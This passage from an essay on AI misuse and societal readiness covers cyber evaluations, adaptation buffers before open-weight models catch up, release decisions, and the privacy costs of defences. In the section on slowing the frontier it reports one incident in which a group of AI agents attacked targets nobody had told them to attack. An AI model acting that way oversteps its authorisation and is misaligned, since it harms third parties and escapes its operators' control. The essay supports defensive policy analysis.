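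AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what customers can do with the public versions. They are still relevant to readiness, because defences have to work against attackers whose models have no safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

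The pace of AI improvement can help to decide when to repeat a test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models were well ahead of that trend. At the February rate, the tasks become about 1.6 times as long in three months and almost six times as long in a year, so a yearly test of a network's defences would be out of date for much of the year.

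Some defences need less frequent testing. A better AI model doesn't change the size of the particles that a respirator has to filter, but it may quickly get around a scam filter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a useful routine for defences like the scam filter, in which the developer's testers keep working after the model's release and search social media and black markets for new methods, as criminals would.

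### A short evaluation template

The template below applies these checks to the invented hospital defence from the start of this section. Shah and colleagues suggest giving people who test AI safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defence, because real attackers may put in far more effort than testers. Evaluators can do the same in the adaptive test.

| Item | Question to answer | Hospital example |
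|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who is trying to do what, and with which AI? | Criminals use the best open-weight model to encrypt patient records |
| Baseline | How hard is the attack without the defence? | 2 days |
| Coverage | What share of possible targets has the defence in working order? | 60 of the region's 100 hospitals |
| Effectiveness | How hard is the attack with the defence, and can people still do their work? | 6 days, and doctors can still open the records |
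| Adaptive test | What happens if attackers know about the defence, keep trying and can choose other targets? | 2 days, because the testers choose an unprotected hospital |
| Retest date | When will the result be out of date? | In three months, or as soon as a stronger open-weight model appears |

The defence triples the effort for criminals who want to attack one particular protected hospital, but adds none for those who will attack any hospital in the region, because they can choose an unprotected one. If most criminals don't mind which hospital they attack, the region would gain more by extending the defence to the other 40 hospitals than by raising the effort required from six days to ten.

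## Can readiness justify releasing a more capable model?

A developer that wants to release a stronger model could point to defences that have passed such tests and argue that society is ready for it. People made a similar argument before today's chatbots existed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. But researchers at the University of Washington shared Grover, a model they had designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and build tools against it. They later let anyone download it.

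*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that supporters of openness had borrowed much of their reasoning from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps people fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this reasoning would work as well for AI.

For readiness to justify a release, four premises have to hold:

1. The model strengthens defenders.
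2. Defences will be in place before attackers gain as much from the model.
3. The harm that remains is tolerable.
4. The developer has taken account of the people whom the defences don't reach.

A developer has to justify release separately for each kind of misuse, because a premise that is true of cyberattacks can be false of biological attacks.

### Does the model strengthen defenders?

Strong models clearly help cybersecurity defenders, having found thousands of serious flaws that people had missed. However, this justifies giving the model to defenders rather than to everyone. Anthropic's partners repaired their software while the public had no access to Mythos Preview. A general release mainly helps defenders who can't get into a restricted-access programme, such as a volunteer maintainer or a town's water company, and only if they have someone who can use the model. A general release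 may also give attackers more targets. Pendleton and colleagues argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

A stronger model could help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but trials and manufacturing cause most of the delay in making them available. The laboratories that would use it are also fairly easy to identify, so a developer could give them access without releasing the model to the public. Vaccine and treatment development is therefore a weak reason for general release, even if the model is very useful to vaccine researchers.

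A better model can help counter scams and propaganda by helping banks spot suspicious payments and platforms find fake accounts. Detecting AI-made content is less promising, because attackers can use the detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The detector regained its accuracy only after training on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

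### Will defences arrive in time?

The time available depends on how quickly a capability spreads. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes between policies that target the best models of the day, which only a few companies can afford to train, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A fixed capability is harder to control because, according to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

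Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the interval before a capability spreads, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier, so that defenders start work before the capability appears.

The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, which is roughly the length of the buffer. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months by the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates may rest on different methods, but they suggest that the buffer is shrinking. The table compares the buffer with one installation time from each domain.

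| Domain | Defence | Time to put in place | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Repairing known flaws in firewalls and similar devices | 32 days (median) | Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws that year |
| Biological attacks | American DNA screening policy | 11 months from publication to full force | Covers only federally funded buyers and their suppliers |
| Deception and persuasion | American duty on platforms to remove intimate images | 12 months from the law to the deadline | Victims have to find the images and request removal |

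The typical software repair can be completed within even a three-month buffer. The other two defences take nearly 12 months, not counting the time a government takes to decide on them. The American screening policy will take full effect a quarter of a century after scientists first synthesised poliovirus.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the length of the buffer matters. Suppose that every four months, half of the organisations still lacking a defence install it. Of the organisations that initially lacked the defence, 59% would still be unprotected after three months and 12.5% after 12 months. If researchers had forecast the capability six months earlier, or developers had delayed the open release by six months, these figures would fall to 21% and 4%.

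Publishing the weights of a frontier model leaves no buffer, because attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case, no one would know the buffer had started until it was over.

Defenders are slow for reasons a better model doesn't remove. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated another program on it that depends on something older than the iPhone. The owner needs a budget and several approvals to replace the computer, but an attacker with an automated system doesn't need either to attack it.

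### Are social weaknesses harder to patch than software?

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would be harder to defend against than ordinary software flaws because it often exploits the way people deal with each other. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to give up. Software flaws are easier to fix because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

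Later experience supports what Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about people. Phishing training barely reduces clicks, the effects of lessons on spotting fakes fade, and listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real one. Warnings about fakes can also do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe feared that people who learned to distrust fakes would also distrust true information, and Bernardi and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", in which a public figure dismisses genuine evidence as fake.

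But some social weaknesses have been easier to patch than this suggests, because an institution stands between the criminal and the victim. A bank can hold a suspicious payment without teaching anyone to recognise a cloned voice. Such measures may have contributed to the fall in Australia's scam losses.

Software has been harder to patch than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed. Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, and no single update could fix every copy of Brotli. Another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, posed a similar problem. Building owners had no simple remedy except to replace the locks, one building at a time.

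Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains both results. They say that how practical a defence is depends partly on whether someone can impose it centrally or many people have to act separately. This now seems a better guide than whether the weakness is social or technical. Browser updates and payment delays can be imposed centrally, but old hospital scanners and voters' trust in videos can't be fixed that way, so both remain exposed for longer.

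Biology has examples of each. A government can impose DNA screening on a limited number of suppliers, but it has to deliver vaccines to millions of people. Some diseases have no vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV as an example.

### Is the remaining harm tolerable, and for whom?

Most cyberattacks do damage that people can repair, such as by restoring a company's files or paying an insurance claim. Society already lives with thousands of such attacks a year, so a modest increase might be acceptable in return for safer software later. A developer has to separately assess the risk of an attack that shuts several hospitals at once, because that harm may not be repairable.

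Most of the expected harm from biological attacks comes from the worst case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's release adds a 0.1% chance per year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and defences that prevent 90% of them still leave 1,000. In most years nobody would die, but the harm from one bad year couldn't be reversed. Nobody can estimate the real numbers well, and that uncertainty is a reason to demand more evidence about biological attacks than about cyberattacks before a release.

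Some harms from deception are easier to undo than others. Banks can refund stolen money. Governments can repeat an election. Bernardi and colleagues, who advise caution about doing so, note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done it. But nobody can reliably take back a fake nude image once people have copied it.

It also matters who decides how much harm is tolerable, because a developer profits from the release while most of the people at risk have no say in it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push to adopt military AI leaves life-and-death decisions to technologists instead of legislatures. For civilian models, a legislature or regulator could set the limit and require the developer to prove that it has stayed within it.

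The people left exposed are often easy to identify in advance. They include patients of hospitals with equipment that nobody can patch, residents of countries that would get a vaccine last, and older people in places where banks don't refund scam losses. Some of them will never use the model. The developer should do more than mention them in a document. It could estimate how much worse off they would be, help protect them before the release, or keep the relevant safeguard until someone else has protected them.

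On present evidence, the four premises can support a staged release of a model with strong cyber skills, starting with defenders, if the developer keeps its safeguards in place. They don't support publishing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Vaccine researchers don't need the weights to be public, attackers would get them immediately, and nobody could recall them. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system along these lines, in which developers openly release a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed.

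### What the main camps want

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put resilience at the centre of responses to AI, and call it "the most neglected component today". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a non-profit research group that will study how institutions can adapt to AI. Because they expect capable models to remain widely available, they want several kinds of defence, only one of which is making models behave as intended. They criticise people who treat slower progress as the main way to keep society safe, but accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

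Kapoor and colleagues also believe that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. This is more reassuring about job losses than about misuse, because a hospital has to change its procedures before it can defend itself with AI, whereas a small criminal group has few procedures to change. If institutions are slow to adapt, defences may arrive later than attacks. That strengthens the case Kapoor and colleagues make for investing in resilience, but weakens any case for relying on it before a release.

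**Slow the frontier.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and during the Hugging Face incident a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. His plan has three steps:

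- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, which would be hard to verify.

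Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but wants to use the time mainly to make AI systems themselves safer.

For misuse, the benefit of Amodei's plan to slow the frontier depends on how many other developers slow down too. Suppose the best closed models would gain a dangerous capability in January and open-weight models would follow 12 months later. If the leading companies delay the capability until July but open-weight developers don't slow down, attackers still get it on the same date, and defenders have only six months to use the stronger models first. If open-weight developers are also delayed by six months, perhaps because they learn from the leaders' models, everyone has six more months to prepare.

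Critics also doubt Amodei on this point. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on, and calls Anthropic's new unilateral steps modest. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but argues that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

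Bernardi and colleagues want societies to adapt while developers still restrict dangerous capabilities, for instance by releasing models in stages. This position fits the evidence best, but it is hard to carry out. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies often fail to adapt because too few people understand the risk, institutions lack the capacity to act, or countries don't coordinate.

Others want an international agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can show how to do it safely. Supporters accept that a ban would give up useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think a race would be worse. They mainly fear that people would lose control of such a system, and readiness against criminals and terrorists doesn't address that. Toner likewise limits the case for adaptation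 buffers to misuse. But a ban on future systems would not remove the models people have already downloaded, so its supporters need societal readiness too.

### When a promised defence excuses a weaker safeguard

Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss leads people to take more risks. Readiness could have this effect on developers. A company might drop an expensive safeguard because a government has announced a screening law, even though the law won't apply for another year. Google's framework already contains a mild version of this reasoning in its recommendations for securing model weights.

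Large pledges increase the temptation because they can make the public feel protected long before anyone has installed a defence. Woollaston reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged billions of dollars for AI resilience and for curing diseases. This doesn't mean that OpenAI has weakened any safeguard as a result.

One answer is to let a safety case count only defences that people have already installed and tested. The table applies this rule to some invented claims.

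| The developer's claim | What the evidence shows | Credit in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| "The flaw has a patch" | The patch is out, but nobody knows how many users have it | None until someone measures installation |
| "Hospitals can restore their files" | Every hospital in the region did so in a drill last month | Yes for ransomware, none for stolen patient records |
| "DNA suppliers screen orders" | Most stopped planted test orders, but two well-known suppliers don't screen | Little, because a buyer can choose those two |
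| "A new law will require refunds for scam victims" | The law takes effect next year | None yet |

The rule would be hard for developers to follow. They don't run hospitals or DNA companies, so they would need evidence from the people who do, and some of that evidence is confidential. A public body could, for example, inspect the results of test orders and confirm them without naming the suppliers that failed. Developers would also have to give each piece of evidence an expiry date, keep checking that the defence still works, and say in advance what they will do if it lapses.

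The developer could restore a safeguard or restrict access if the model ran on its own servers, but could do neither for an open-weight model. A cautious rule for open-weight releases would therefore count only defences likely to last as long as the model remains useful to attackers. That might exclude a stockpile of respirators, since a government could fail to replace them.

Several developers could also rely on the same defence at once. This is not a problem with offline backups, which limit the damage whichever model the attacker used. But a national response team can handle only so many incidents. If five companies each assume that the team will deal with the extra attacks their model enables, it may be able to handle the attacks from any one model but not from all five.

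One objection is that the rule is circular, because defenders may need the new model to build the defences that would justify its release. Early access for defenders largely solves this, since the developer can wait for them to install and test what they build, and then count those defences in its case for release. A more serious objection is that a government could block a useful model by neglecting its own defences. But the rule would still allow the release, provided the developer relied on its own safeguards until the government acted.

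Developers may also say that a rival will release a similar model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe considered this excuse for publishing risky research, and recommended that researchers ignore it and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer justifies a release by counting on defences that don't exist yet, rivals will release similar models, just as each developer predicted.

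### The opposite mistake

A society can also rely on safeguards for too long. As long as the best models refuse dangerous requests, few incidents occur, and a finance ministry sees little reason to pay for defences. Then an open-weight model reaches the same capabilities, and the society has wasted the time it had to prepare.

Something like this may have happened with biology. In 2025 Toner wrote that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of this capability. The American screening policy takes full effect about two years later, and Britain and the EU still have no mandatory screening. If the Singapore Consensus estimate holds for this capability, open-weight models will have reached it well before the American policy is fully in force.

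The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that cheap models on local hardware have made it impossible to enforce limits on the models' answers or to detect people who use them to develop weapons. It concludes that methods modelled on nuclear arms control are no longer sufficient. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* warns that too much emphasis on keeping AI from adversaries could weaken American security, and calls for more attention to hardening the systems people use. Despite these arguments, safeguards remain useful because they delay attackers who depend on a developer's service, and defenders can use that delay if they begin at once.

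Keeping a capability restricted indefinitely would also become increasingly intrusive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI can be misused but notes that controlling nuclear weapons has involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In Toner's thought experiment, the amount of uranium needed keeps falling until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

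### What the defences themselves cost

Readiness can require surveillance too. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn to recognize normal activity and respond to anything unusual. These models would train on vast amounts of data about ordinary activity, as well as on attacks such as phishing and card fraud. Someone has to collect that data, and a government could later search it for protesters instead of criminals.

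Detecting cloned voices has the same problem, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted. A detector might have to monitor everyone's calls, and even a very accurate one would raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of every 100 million calls are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the real calls. It would catch 950 fakes and flag about 100,000 genuine calls, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. If the phone company blocked every flagged call, nearly all the calls it blocked would be genuine.

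Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could require proof that an account belongs to a human. This would make networks of fake accounts harder to run, but if the platform also learned who its users are, it could expose dissidents and abuse victims who need to stay anonymous. Designers can reduce such privacy risks by requesting proof only that someone is a person, analysing calls on the customer's own phone, and deleting data quickly. Courts and independent auditors would still have to check that officials don't use the systems for other purposes.

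Payment delays, offline backups, respirators and cleaner air require little or no new information about ordinary people. When one of these protects about as well as a monitoring system, it is the better choice.

Some defences can also help attackers directly. A tool that finds flaws for owners to repair will find the same flaws for an attacker. Someone with a private copy of a DNA screening program could keep altering a sequence until it passed, just as Grover's filtered articles became harder to detect. Suppliers can limit this by running the screening on a server that identifies users and detects repeated attempts. A downloadable program reaches more small suppliers, but its developers can't see who is testing it.
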